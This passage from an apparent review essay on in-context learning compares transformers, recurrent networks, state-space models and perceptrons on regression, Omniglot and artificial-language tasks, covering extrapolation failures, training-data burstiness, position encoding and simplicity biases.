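Simple methods did better at this distance. In a similar test with a standard deviation of 10, a twelve-layer transformer had an error of 74, while averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples gave an error of 4. Adding layers reduced the transformer's error from 153 with one layer to 65 with 18, but it remained high.

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) found the same failure with polynomials of degree one to six and traced it to the architecture. They trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on wider ranges. For straight lines, the squared error was 0.000009 on the training range, 0.04 at twice the range, 0.62 at three times and 27 at ten times. Least squares was exact at every range because the examples had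 no noise.

They identify two possible causes. The first is normalisation: just before the output, most transformers rescale the final internal vector to a limited size. They prove that this puts a fixed upper bound on the output, whatever the prompt. So no amount of training data can teach such a model to follow a sloping line over an unlimited range of inputs. Language models avoid this particular limit because they write numbers as digits.

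The second is that attention becomes too concentrated. When the query was far outside the training range, the first layer effectively used only about two positions in the prompt, so most examples hardly influenced the answer.

Neither cause accounts for the whole failure. A model trained without the final normalisation had an error of 36 at ten times the range, even worse than before. Spreading attention more evenly didn't help, whether after training or throughout it. Models trained with each of several other types of attention, including linear attention, also failed outside the training range.

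The failure persisted across many changes of architecture, which may point to the coverage explanation. But a lack of large values in training can't be the whole explanation, because the failure also persisted when the researchers rescaled the outputs in each prompt to a standard size and scaled the prediction back afterwards. This rescaling should have turned a steep line into a familiar one.

### Shifted inputs

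A model can also fail when the task is familiar and only the inputs change. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained models on linear regression with ten inputs, each normally distributed around zero. For testing, they moved the mean of every input to 2 (a mild shift) or 4 (a severe one), which increased the typical length of an input vector from about 3 to about 7 or 13. The distribution of tasks stayed the same, so the ideal predictor was still least squares, or ridge regression when the outputs were noisy.

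They compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons designed for sets of examples. The perceptrons process each input-output pair separately, average the results and combine the average with the query. This design suits regression, where the order of the examples doesn't matter, but the transformers were more accurate even without a shift. Under the mild shift, the transformers' accuracy declined gradually while the perceptrons became erratic, and both failed under the severe shift.

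The difference under the mild shift is evidence for the architecture explanation, because both kinds of model had trained on the same data distribution. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that a model's rank without a shift didn't predict its rank with one, so a test on familiar inputs is a poor guide to which model will perform better on unfamiliar ones.

Hill and colleagues also argue from these results that transformers don't learn to carry out least squares or gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, since neither method would have failed on the half of the input space left out of training. They suggest that Garg and colleagues saw better results with shifted inputs because the shift was between the examples and the query, not between training and testing.

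This is compatible with the similarity to a fitted model that Wang and colleagues found, because they changed the rule but kept the inputs within the training distribution. A transformer may behave like a linear fit on familiar inputs without running a procedure that works on all inputs.

Some sequence models may avoid this failure. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a twelve-layer transformer did poorly on least-squares problems with unfamiliar target values, while a convolution-based model applied iteratively had 10,000 times less error. Because the models differed in both architecture and how they were applied, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

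### Were small models bound to fail?

After Yadlowsky and colleagues published their paper, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that transformers were clearly "not the road to human-level intelligence". Business Insider, which quoted him, said the paper's model was on the scale of GPT-2 rather than GPT-4, but it had less than a tenth as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2.

The small number of training families may matter more than the size of the model. A model trained on separate lines and cosines never benefits from adding them, because every training prompt contains only one kind of function. Its failure on sums is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of families, many of them combinations of others. The results of Zhang and colleagues strengthen this objection, since training on a single kind of sum removed most of the failure. The objection is only to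 how far the failure extends, not to broader coverage as the remedy.

Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy on two more realistic tasks. In the first, LLaMA-2 had to carry out instructions by calling outside software tools. They trained one version on instructions that needed a single tool, and another on those plus some that needed several. On new combinations of tools, the first version scored 24.1% without examples in the prompt and 26.3% with 16 examples, while the second scored 29.0% and 32.0%. Broader training helped, but most of its advantage was present without examples. Adding the examples raised the scores by 2.2 and 3.0 points, respectively.

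The second task was translation, with models trained from scratch on English and German. The models had to translate sentences that mixed words from both languages into English. One model had trained on translating mixed sentences into German but not into English. It scored 35.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and examples in the prompt raised this to 37.7. The better of the two models trained only on ordinary translation improved from 33.3 to 34.7. On ordinary German-to-English translation, the model trained on exactly that task still scored higher.

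Zhang and colleagues tested whether large-scale pretraining would change the result by fine-tuning LLaMA-3 (continuing its training) on function fitting, instead of starting with a small untrained network. The model failed to learn compositions, where the output of one function becomes the input of another, when the fine-tuning data contained only single functions, but when the data included a few compositions, it learned others from the prompt. The small transformers had shown the same pattern, so LLaMA-3's size and vast training text were not enough to overcome the failure.

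The LLaMA-3 result weakens the objection that the earlier models were too small. It doesn't settle what pretraining contributes, because fine-tuning on single functions may have limited LLaMA-3 to predicting such functions. Evaluating a large model on the same test functions without changing its weights would separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning.

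## Experiments that hold the data fixed and change the architecture

Most of the experiments so far varied the training data and used only transformers. Researchers can instead train different architectures on the same sequences. Any difference in what the models learn must then come from the architecture or from how well the researchers tuned each model. Chan and colleagues varied both the data and the architecture in their experiments with Omniglot characters.

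### Bursty prompts and rare characters

Each training prompt contained eight characters with their labels, followed by a query character. Since each character's label was fixed, a model could always answer from memory. In some prompts, called "bursty", the query character also appeared three times among the examples, so the model could copy its label instead. A second character also appeared three times, to stop the model from choosing the most common label.

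The remaining prompts contained characters drawn at random from a set of 1,600. The query's character appears among the eight examples in only about 0.5% of these prompts, so a model gains almost nothing from using the examples. Natural text is bursty in a similar sense, since an unusual name may occur several times on one page and then not again for hundreds of pages.

Transformers learned better in context and memorised less when the training data contained a greater number of bursty prompts. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. This was partly because each character came up less often, which slows memorisation. But models trained on 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after seeing each character the same number of times as models trained on fewer. The transformers needed both burstiness and a large number of rare characters to learn in context.

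Two other changes to the data helped. In one, each character had several labels but kept the same label throughout each prompt. In the other, each character appeared in drawings by 20 people instead of as a single fixed image. Chan and colleagues had not expected the second change to help, because it makes the characters harder to recognise, but it hindered memorisation more than it hindered in-context learning.

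These changes only made copying from the prompt more useful relative to memorising. The training data still did not include the test task, in which new characters have random labels. The results therefore support a version of the coverage explanation in which the structure of the training data matters as well as the range of tasks.

Under most conditions, a transformer either learned in context or memorised labels. It did both when the frequency of the characters followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common character appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow the same law. Chan and colleagues expanded the set to 12,800 characters by rotating and flipping the originals, and the ten most common account for about 29% of appearances. The transformer memorised the labels of those ten and used the prompt to label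 new characters.

### Recurrent networks on the same prompts

Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network and with an LSTM. They kept the image encoder, the loss and the training prompts, 90% of which were bursty. They tried each network at two depths, with 15 random combinations of training settings at each depth. No recurrent network did better than chance on the in-context test.

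The transformers memorised as well as the recurrent networks or slightly better, so a simple trade-off between memorisation and in-context learning doesn't explain the result. The models were only roughly the same size, with 831,000 parameters in the 12-layer transformer and 628,000 in the 12-layer LSTM.

The result seems to conflict with a general argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025). The training loss is a sum over positions in the sequence, and the lowest possible loss at each position is the uncertainty that remains about the next item given everything before it. If the statistics of the sequence don't change with position, this uncertainty can't increase as the context grows, and in most sequences it decreases. Any architecture that reaches the minimum loss must therefore use the context to the same extent.

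The Omniglot prompts are consistent with this argument because each character determines its own label. Once a model has memorised the labels, the examples in the prompt tell it nothing more about the answer, so it can reach the minimum loss without using them. Whether it copies from the prompt when it is given a new character then depends on the architecture and the training procedure. Riechers and colleagues limit their claim to prompts from the training distribution and leave open how architecture affects other cases.

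### Thirteen architectures

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with more architectures and more tasks. Their thirteen models fall into five groups:

- *Older recurrent networks*: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, and a GRU, which is a simplified LSTM.
- *Convolutional networks*: LightConv and DynamicConv, which combine the items in a fixed window of recent positions.
- *State-space models and relatives*: S4, H3, Hyena and Mamba.
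- *Relatives of linear attention*: RetNet and RWKV.
- *Transformers*: small models with the designs of GPT-2 and Llama 2.

The researchers trained each architecture from scratch on associative recall, linear regression and a classification task in which the model had to assign a point to its cluster. They varied the learning rate, depth and random seed, for at least 243 runs per architecture. Because some architectures have far fewer parameters per layer than others, the researchers also trained larger versions of the smaller models, with about 500,000 parameters each.

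Every architecture learned in context on the easiest version of each task, so in-context learning doesn't require attention. In five-dimensional regression, each architecture's best run had an error of 0.07 or less after 31 examples, compared with about 5 for always answering zero.

The models' performance differed more on harder tasks. The table shows their squared error on 20-dimensional regression, where always answering zero gives an error of about 20. The outputs had no noise, and training prompts had at most 32 examples.

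| Architecture | Best run, 31 examples | Average run, 31 examples | Best run, 1,023 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design | 0.01 | 0.42 | 20.40 |
| RetNet | 0.02 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| Mamba | 0.03 | 2.55 | 41.25 |
| Hyena | 1.16 | 3.44 | 22.66 |
| RWKV | 2.44 | 4.37 | 6.94 |
| LSTM | 4.39 | 13.79 | 9.80 |
| GRU | 4.94 | 13.52 | 6.78 |
| Simple recurrent network | 8.08 | 15.94 | 6.17 |

In their best runs, RetNet and Mamba were almost as accurate as the Llama 2 design, but on average they were clearly worse. The LSTM and the GRU also did much worse on average than in their best runs. Lee and colleagues found that the good results of the older recurrent networks were hard to reproduce and depended on a few lucky combinations of settings. Comparing best runs therefore shows whether an architecture can learn a task, but not how reliably it does so.

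Trying the same learning rates on every architecture gives each the same number of attempts, but the rates may suit some architectures better than others. Some of the difference in the averages may therefore be due to tuning.

No architecture was best at everything. On the hardest classification task, with eight clusters, Mamba was the most accurate when given 255 examples. Tong and Pehlevan also cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which state-space models and their hybrids with transformers learned in context about as well as transformers.

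### Memorising or using the prompt

Lee and colleagues then trained all thirteen architectures on the Omniglot task with four different shares of bursty prompts. Almost every run reached near-perfect accuracy on its training prompts, so these models had learned to memorise, to copy from the prompt, or both. Testing them on new characters showed which of these each model had learned.

Without bursty prompts, no architecture learned in context. When half the prompts were bursty, the Llama 2 design and Hyena strongly favoured using the prompt. The GPT-2 design, Mamba, H3 and RWKV did so consistently only when the share was 90%. Even when all the prompts were bursty, RetNet, S4, the convolutional networks and the older recurrent networks usually memorised. Architecture therefore affects how large a share of bursty prompts a model needs to learn in context.

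RetNet learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs, which was surprising because it had been one of the best architectures at regression. An architecture can therefore be good at learning from a prompt when it has to, as in regression, but rarely do so when it can memorise instead.

Unlike Chan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues got recurrent networks to learn in context on this task. With 90% bursty prompts, the GRU's best run reached 82% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) after 30,000 training steps, but fell to 57% by the end of training. The best runs of the simple recurrent network and the LSTM peaked at 68% and 67%, compared with 95% for the Llama 2 design, which was still at 90% at the end. Averaged over all runs, the recurrent networks failed, and Lee and colleagues attribute their occasional success to luck in the choice of settings.

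The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Chan and colleagues trained 30 LSTMs. If LSTMs had RetNet's success rate of 2 in 108 runs, there would be a 57% chance that all 30 would fail. Their experiment is good evidence that recurrent networks rarely learn in context on these data, but weak evidence that they can't.

The two transformers also differed from each other. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cause is position encoding, which represents where each item stands in the sequence. The GPT-2 design learns a separate vector for each position. The Llama 2 design uses rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that their match reflects the distance between two items. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation on the Omniglot task by changing only the encoding.

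### Prompts longer than those in training

In the regression and recall tasks, every example in a prompt follows the same rule, so more examples should never make a good learner worse. But on prompts much longer than those in training, most architectures got worse, and the transformers were among the worst affected. In the table above, the Llama 2 design was almost perfect with 31 examples, but with 1,023 it did no better than always answering zero. The GPT-2 design's error on these long prompts was above 80.

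The older recurrent networks performed better as the number of examples grew. From 31 to 127 examples, the GRU's error on 20-dimensional regression fell from 4.94 to 1.61, the lowest of the thirteen architectures at that length, but it rose again with more examples. On the easiest version of associative recall, the best LSTM was 99% accurate with both 31 and 1,023 examples, while the Llama 2 design's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. The LSTM's state was large enough for this task because the prompt repeated the same few pairs many times.

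The GPT-2 design's failure on longer prompts is unsurprising because its vectors for positions beyond the training length are never trained. To test how much position encoding matters in general, Lee and colleagues trained otherwise identical transformers with four kinds of encoding and with none. On prompts of the training length, the choice made almost no difference to recall or regression. On longer prompts, the best transformers with no encoding, or with the fixed sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer, recalled pairs almost perfectly at every length. Removing the encoding also helped most in regression, though accuracy still declined.

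The failure at recall therefore came from the position encoding rather than from attention. The order of the pairs doesn't matter in this task, so a transformer doesn't need position encoding and can do the task at any length without it. Order does matter in language, and the transformer with no position encoding had the highest loss in Lee and colleagues' language-modelling test. A comparison of transformers with recurrent networks on long prompts can thus depend on the choice of position encoding, which has little to do with either architecture.

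### Perceptrons at equal compute

Tong and Pehlevan compared transformers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and a simplified MLP-Mixer by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, because models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation to train. A Mixer has no attention. It alternates between combining the numbers within each item and combining items across positions. Unlike a plain MLP, it applies the same weights to every item in the first step.

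Given enough computation, the Mixer matched the near-optimal error of the transformers and plain MLPs on short regression prompts. With less computation, the transformers were slightly better. On a classification task similar to the Omniglot one, all three reached almost zero loss, and the plain MLPs did slightly better than the others when computation was limited.

Tong and Pehlevan also repeated the experiment in which Raventós and colleagues varied the number of distinct training tasks. All three architectures behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few regression tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. The transformers switched with somewhat fewer tasks than the other two. In the classification task, a similar transition came somewhat later for the plain MLPs than for transformers and Mixers.

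This is some of the best evidence for the coverage explanation. Three very different architectures go through the same transition as the number of pretraining tasks grows, and the architecture only changes how many tasks that takes. However, the evidence covers new tasks from the training distribution, and doesn't show whether the three architectures would also fail in the same way on a region or family of tasks left out of training.

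In regression, the architectures performed very differently on long prompts. As the number of examples grew, the plain MLP's error rose until the model did no better than always answering zero, meaning it learned nothing in context. That point may be 64 (2⁶) examples rather than 26, since most of the other settings in the experiments are powers of two. The Mixer stayed close to optimal even on very long prompts, while the transformer's error rose slightly.

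A likely reason is that a plain MLP has separate weights for every position in the prompt, so it must learn how to use an example separately at each position. The Mixer and the transformer share weights between positions, an inductive bias that suits this task because the rule is the same for every example. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the plain MLP's failure, since it handled longer prompts without difficulty in the classification task.

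Tong and Pehlevan also found a case in which more varied training data made in-context learning harder. In one version of the classification task, the clusters came from a large but fixed set, so a model could either memorise their labels or use the prompt. In another, every prompt had new clusters, so a model could only use the prompt. With 16 or more examples per prompt, all three architectures learned to use the prompt in the first version, but none fully learned the second. In the second, they identified the two labels in the prompt and guessed between them. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that repeated clusters make the early stages of learning easier, as a curriculum would.

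### Learning a language from examples

Regression and recall may be too simple to show how the architectures differ. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task, in which the model reads strings from an artificial language and must predict how further strings continue.

A small random machine called a finite automaton, with 4 to 12 states, defines each language. Each state allows one to four next symbols, all equally likely, and producing a symbol moves the machine to another state. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one machine. The test machines come from the same distribution as the training machines but didn't appear in training. A model can't solve these tasks just by looking up one earlier example or fitting one formula.

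Akyürek and colleagues trained ten architectures on sets of 150 to 40,000 prompts. They measured how often a model's most likely next symbol was one the language allowed, and how close its probabilities were to the true ones. Transformers did much better than all the others on both. Most of the others did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a very large amount of training data.

By contrast, nine of the ten architectures learned associative recall from 5,000 training prompts. On recall alone, the architectures would have seemed nearly equivalent.

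The recurrent networks did worse than the transformers even though not all of them share a theoretical limitation of transformers. Akyürek and colleagues note that transformers with limited numerical precision can't recognise some regular languages, the class that finite automata define, even when trained on just one of them.

### How the transformers did it

The transformers seem to have succeeded by using an n-gram model, which is cruder but accurate enough, instead of working out the machine behind each language. To predict what follows the symbols "ab", an n-gram model finds every earlier "ab" in the prompt and counts what came next. If "c" followed three times and "d" once, it gives "c" a probability of 75%.

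Akyürek and colleagues examined the attention weights of an eight-layer transformer and found a circuit that could do this. Heads (separate attention units) in the second and third layers each attended to the previous symbol, which let the model represent the last two symbols together. A head in the fifth layer then attended to whatever had followed the same two symbols earlier in the prompt.

The transformer's predictions fit this account too. Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences. In the example above, if the language allows "c" and "d" equally often, the estimates of 75% and 25% are at a distance of 0.25 from the truth. On average, a large transformer's predictions were at a distance of 0.36 from the true probabilities, 0.21 from the predictions of a model that counted what followed the last two symbols,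 and 0.16 from those of a model that learned how to combine counts for contexts of different lengths.

This supports the architecture explanation more directly than a ranking of models does, because it identifies the component that matters. Akyürek and colleagues then built such heads, with the matching rule fixed in advance, into recurrent and convolutional models, and these models improved on the same task. Adding the heads to models with 340 million parameters, including transformers, also reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on ordinary text by up to 6.7%.

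The size of the training set may explain why architecture mattered so much in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments and so little in Tong and Pehlevan's. Tong and Pehlevan generated new data throughout training, which they note helps MLPs because they have weaker inductive biases. They expect architectures with stronger biases to do better when data are limited. Akyürek and colleagues did use limited data, and adding layers made most of their non-transformers overfit while transformers kept improving. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the amount of data is only one possible explanation.

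### Unfamiliar inputs and symbols

Most of these comparisons tested models on new tasks from the training distribution. Tong and Pehlevan also tested models on tasks adapted from psychology, which depend on relations between the items in a prompt.

In one task, the model saw five evenly spaced points on a circle and had to choose the one closest to a query point. The MLPs learned this with less computation than the transformers. When Tong and Pehlevan changed the size of the circle after training, the MLPs still did well, while the transformers quickly failed. But when they put the points in random order instead of clockwise, every model did poorly.

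In another task, the model had to identify which of six points had been moved away from the rest. The distance was always 5 in training. At greater distances, which should make the task easier, the MLPs were always right but the transformers became less accurate. The score that the transformers assigned to the correct point stopped rising as the distance grew.

The cause may be rescaling rather than attention. The transformers in these experiments rescaled their internal vectors after every layer, including the last, and the MLPs did not. This limits how high a score a transformer can give. Naim and colleagues proved the same kind of limit for transformers that fit functions. A fairer test would add the same rescaling to the MLPs or remove it from the transformers.

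MLPs do not always handle unfamiliar inputs better than transformers. In Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's regression experiments, transformers coped better with a mild shift in the inputs than MLPs designed for sets of examples. Which architecture does better therefore depends on the task and the details of each model.

Tong and Pehlevan also tested a stronger built-in preference by giving an MLP the dot products between points instead of the points themselves. On the circle task, the correct answer is the point with the largest dot product with the query, and this model learned the task with the least computation. The same preference hindered the model on a slightly different task, in which five of six points lay on a line and the model had to find the sixth. It failed at this task until Tong and Pehlevan added two more layers.

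Architecture and coverage both mattered when Tong and Pehlevan tested whether a plain MLP could recognise that two symbols were the same. They trained it on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. According to an earlier proof, MLPs can't do this for unseen symbols. But the proof assumes that each symbol activates its own separate input, so nothing the network learns about one symbol applies to another. Tong and Pehlevan removed this obstacle by adding a standard layer that first turns each symbol into a vector of numbers.

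The MLP then did clearly better than chance when the set had more than about 500 symbols, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,000. The extra layer made generalisation possible, but the model also needed enough different symbols in training. Although the task involves no worked examples, the result shows that an apparent limit of an architecture can disappear after a small change to the model and a large increase in variety.

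These tests used unfamiliar inputs but the same rule as in training. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on one task family and tested them on another, but none of these comparisons did that with several architectures. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a different architecture would have learned to add a line and a cosine.

A small language experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They trained the thirteen architectures on simple children's stories, then gave them prompts in which short sentences about a child ended with whether she was happy or sad. One version swapped the two words, so that a child who hurt herself was "happy". A model could get this right only by following the examples instead of what it had learned from the stories. Most of the architectures failed, including both transformers. Hyena improved steadily with up to five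 examples of each kind, but when the words had their normal meanings, its accuracy fell as the number of examples grew. Lee and colleagues could not explain the difference.

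## Which solution training prefers: simplicity and training time

Memorising a finite pool of tasks gives the lowest training loss, but when the pool was large, the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues came close to ridge regression, a more general rule. Something other than the loss must have favoured this rule. The usual proposal is that it is simpler and that training finds simple solutions first. If so, what a model can learn in context depends partly on when training stops.

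### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this proposal into a formula. They trained small transformers on three test beds, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks:

- *Urns*: Each task is an urn with its own proportions of several kinds of ball. The model sees balls drawn one at a time and predicts the next. The memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor counts each kind of ball in the prompt and adds one to every count.
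- *Linear regression*: The task and the two predictors are those of Raventós and colleagues.
- *Classification*: The prompt lists items with labels, and the query is a noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor compares the query with every item in the training pool, and the generalising predictor compares it only with the items in the prompt.

On all three, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first came close to the generalising predictor, then drifted towards the memorising one as training continued.

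Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformer's output as a weighted average:

output = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

They treat pretraining as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, so p is the posterior probability of the memorising one. It follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average training loss is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each complexity as the compressed size of the predictor's code together with any data it needs. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

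The remaining three numbers, α, β and γ, are fitted. The exponent 1 − α is below 1 because networks learn less from each further training step. The parameter β converts program size into difficulty for a transformer, and γ sets the overall speed.

Suppose N^(1−α) is the square root of N, γ · ΔL is 0.1, and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps the right-hand side is 10 − 20 = −10, and the memorising predictor has a weight of about 0.005%. After 40,000 steps the two predictors have equal weight, and after 90,000 the memorising one has 99.995%. If the complexity term were 40, the weights would be equal only after 160,000 steps, so doubling the difference in complexity lets the general rule keep the larger weight for four times as long.

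### How well the formula predicts trained models

For each test bed, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and tested the formula on the rest. They repeated this for different prompt lengths, numbers of dimensions and network widths. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression outputs (an R² of 0.97). The average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

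These figures alone are weak evidence, because both predictors often give good answers and any average of them would too. As a stricter test, Wurgaft and colleagues separately measured the transformer's position between the two predictors and compared it with p. The correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 on every test bed.

The formula also forecasts when a model will lose the general rule, which happens when p reaches one half. This time should grow faster than the number of tasks, because a larger pool makes the memorising predictor more complex and also shrinks ΔL, since the two predictors give increasingly similar answers. To check this with urns, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps on 256 tasks and 10 million on 512, compared with 100,000 for smaller pools. The forecasts were good except for the last two switches they observed, which came later than predicted. They link the delay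 to the learning rate, which they lowered gradually in this experiment.

This leads to a disagreement about the diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that above it, more training moved their transformers closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues report that even with many tasks, their transformers moved slowly towards memorising, and they argue that a large pool of tasks only delays the switch to memorising. If ΔL is small enough, the delay can be longer than any practical training run, so the disagreement may make no difference to someone using the model.

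The formula doesn't apply at the start of training, before a model has learned either predictor, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it only to behaviour on tasks from the training pool. It also assumes a preference for simplicity and doesn't explain where the preference comes from. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a compressed program is a crude measure of how complex a predictor is for a transformer.

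*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) instead measures complexity in the trained network. Its measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates roughly how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low, and a solution that needs less precision counts as simpler. In two-layer transformers trained on regression, Carroll and colleagues also found that error on new tasks fell and then rose again when the task pool was of intermediate size, and their complexity estimates supported the same trade-off. Because the measure depends on the architecture, it is closer to what is simple for a particular network. But it can't be calculated for an abstract predictor, so Carroll and colleagues have no numerical forecast to compare with that of Wurgaft and colleagues.

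### In-context learning that fades

The same reversal occurs on the Omniglot task, where a model can either memorise each character's label or copy it from the prompt. In the original experiments, which stopped after 500,000 training steps, transformers trained entirely on bursty prompts learned to copy. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps. The ability to label new characters from the prompt appeared, peaked and then faded, while memorisation slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

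Adding layers didn't prevent the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and so did letting their frequencies follow Zipf's law. Only a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising. Too strong a penalty brought the decline back.

In-context learning also declined more slowly in wider networks. When Singh and colleagues trained models on data that allowed only one of the two strategies, extra width consistently helped memorising but not copying. They conclude that the strategies compete for space inside the network and that extra width reduces this competition.

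They did not test large language models, but they found the same decline when they replaced the characters with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models. Ordinary text has very many rare items and an uneven distribution, both of which would delay any decline.

A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined what replaced copying in two-layer transformers. The final models had memorised which label belongs to which character but still needed to copy the label from the prompt. When the correct label was in the prompt, they output it 98.7% of the time, even if it stood next to the wrong character. When it was missing, they did little better than chance.

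This hybrid strategy uses much of the same machinery as in-context learning. In both, the second layer finds a label in the prompt and copies it. Only the first layer changes. During in-context learning it links each label to the character before it, and later it stops doing so. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour.

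Because the two strategies share a layer, learning either one also helps the network learn the other. On a task that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up using the hybrid strategy. This may also explain why Tong and Pehlevan's models learned to use the prompt more easily when they could also memorise.

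In-context learning doesn't always fade. In the usual setup, the query and the matching example are different drawings of the same character, so the match between them is imprecise. When the 2025 study used the identical drawing for both, in-context learning persisted in the small transformers and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. Both strategies were still available, so a slight change in how well each one worked was enough to determine which one lasted.

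### What the training loss rewards

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) argues that the loss itself rewards simple explanations of the prompt, whereas the tendency toward simplicity discussed so far works against the loss.

Their argument uses prequential coding, a way of compressing a sequence. An encoder predicts each item from those before it, then records the item using −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it assigned to that item. An item with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 takes 6. The total number of bits is the next-token loss summed over the sequence, which pretraining minimises.

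The total is small only if predictions become accurate after a few examples. In the prompt 1 → 3, 4 → 12, 5 → 15, a learner that fits a line to the first two pairs needs few bits to encode the third. A learner that fits a needlessly curved function to them gives 15 a low probability, so it needs many bits. Both learners fit the first two pairs perfectly, so a loss computed only on those pairs would be the same for both.

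Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture with such a loss. This control model had to predict the label of an example already in its prompt. To stop it from looking up the answer, they made both it and the next-token model first compress the prompt into a short vector. The two models did equally well on new examples when prompts were long, but the control did worse when they were short, and on noisy linear and cubic functions it fitted high-degree curves that followed the noise. Only the objective differed, so this is direct evidence that next-token prediction favours simple rules.

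However, it doesn't solve the puzzle about memorising, because the simplicity of the rule a model infers from a prompt is different from the simplicity of the procedure in its weights for inferring rules. A complete compressed description of the training data would have to include that procedure, but the next-token loss doesn't count its length. Elmoznino and colleagues rely on training over many tasks to keep the procedure simple. On a finite pool of tasks, the memorising predictor still gives the shorter code. Wurgaft and colleagues apply a complexity penalty to the procedure, but this penalty is an assumption about training, not part of the loss.

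The training mixture can also make a transformer favor simple rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on nested families of tasks, where the complex family can reproduce anything the simple one can. When a simple process had generated the prompt, the transformers consistently chose the simple family.

Bayes' rule alone predicts this. Suppose that half the training sequences come from fair coins and half from coins whose bias can be anything. A particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads has a probability of 1/1,024 under a fair coin and 1/2,772 averaged over all biases, so the evidence favours the fair coin by a factor of 2.7. With eight heads, the averaged probability is 1/495, so the evidence favours a biased coin. The flexible family spreads its probability over more outcomes, so it gives a lower probability to data that the simple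 family explains well enough. Any architecture that came close to the ideal learner would show the same preference.

Elmoznino and colleagues also report where current models fall short of their theory:

- *Underfitting*: Their main harder task was based on Mastermind, a game in which the player infers a hidden code from partly correct guesses. With many examples, an ordinary network trained from scratch on each code did better than the in-context learner. They point out that a transformer fits its prompt in a single pass, while gradient training can take as long as it needs.
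- *Dependence on architecture*: Of the designs they compared, only a standard transformer did well on Mastermind. State-space models did better than that transformer on sequences designed to resemble language.
- *Unfamiliar tasks*: GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind than small models trained on the game, and worse than simply predicting how often each answer had appeared in the prompt. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models.

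### Rules from the weights, resemblance from the prompt

The same transformer can generalise differently depending on whether the examples are stored in its context or its weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, by Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, tests this with items that have two features. Suppose that a red circle and a red square are both a "zib" and a blue square is a "tov". The shortest rule that fits uses colour alone, so it makes a blue circle a tov. A learner that classifies by overall resemblance can't decide, because the blue circle shares its shape with one zib and its colour with the tov.

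Transformers that learned such examples through their weights always followed the rule. But when a transformer trained for in-context learning saw them in its prompt, it chose each label about half the time, as expected if it was labelling by resemblance. Its training had favoured neither approach, since both solved every training prompt. Transformers therefore don't have a fixed preference for simple rules.

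Pretrained language models fell in between. Chan and colleagues gave them shape and colour words with nonsense labels. The models already favoured colour, so the researchers compared their answers with a control in which neither feature was more predictive. A 70-billion-parameter model followed the rule more often than the control predicted, a 7-billion-parameter model did so less, and a 1-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on resemblance.

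Adding layers or attention heads to the transformers trained on artificial data did not make them more rule-based. But when they were trained on prompts that could be solved only by applying a rule, they applied rules to new prompts as well. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many such rule-based patterns but that only large models pick them up. This supports a broad form of the coverage explanation, in which a model learns a way of generalising from its training data as well as a set of tasks.

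### Where the preference comes from

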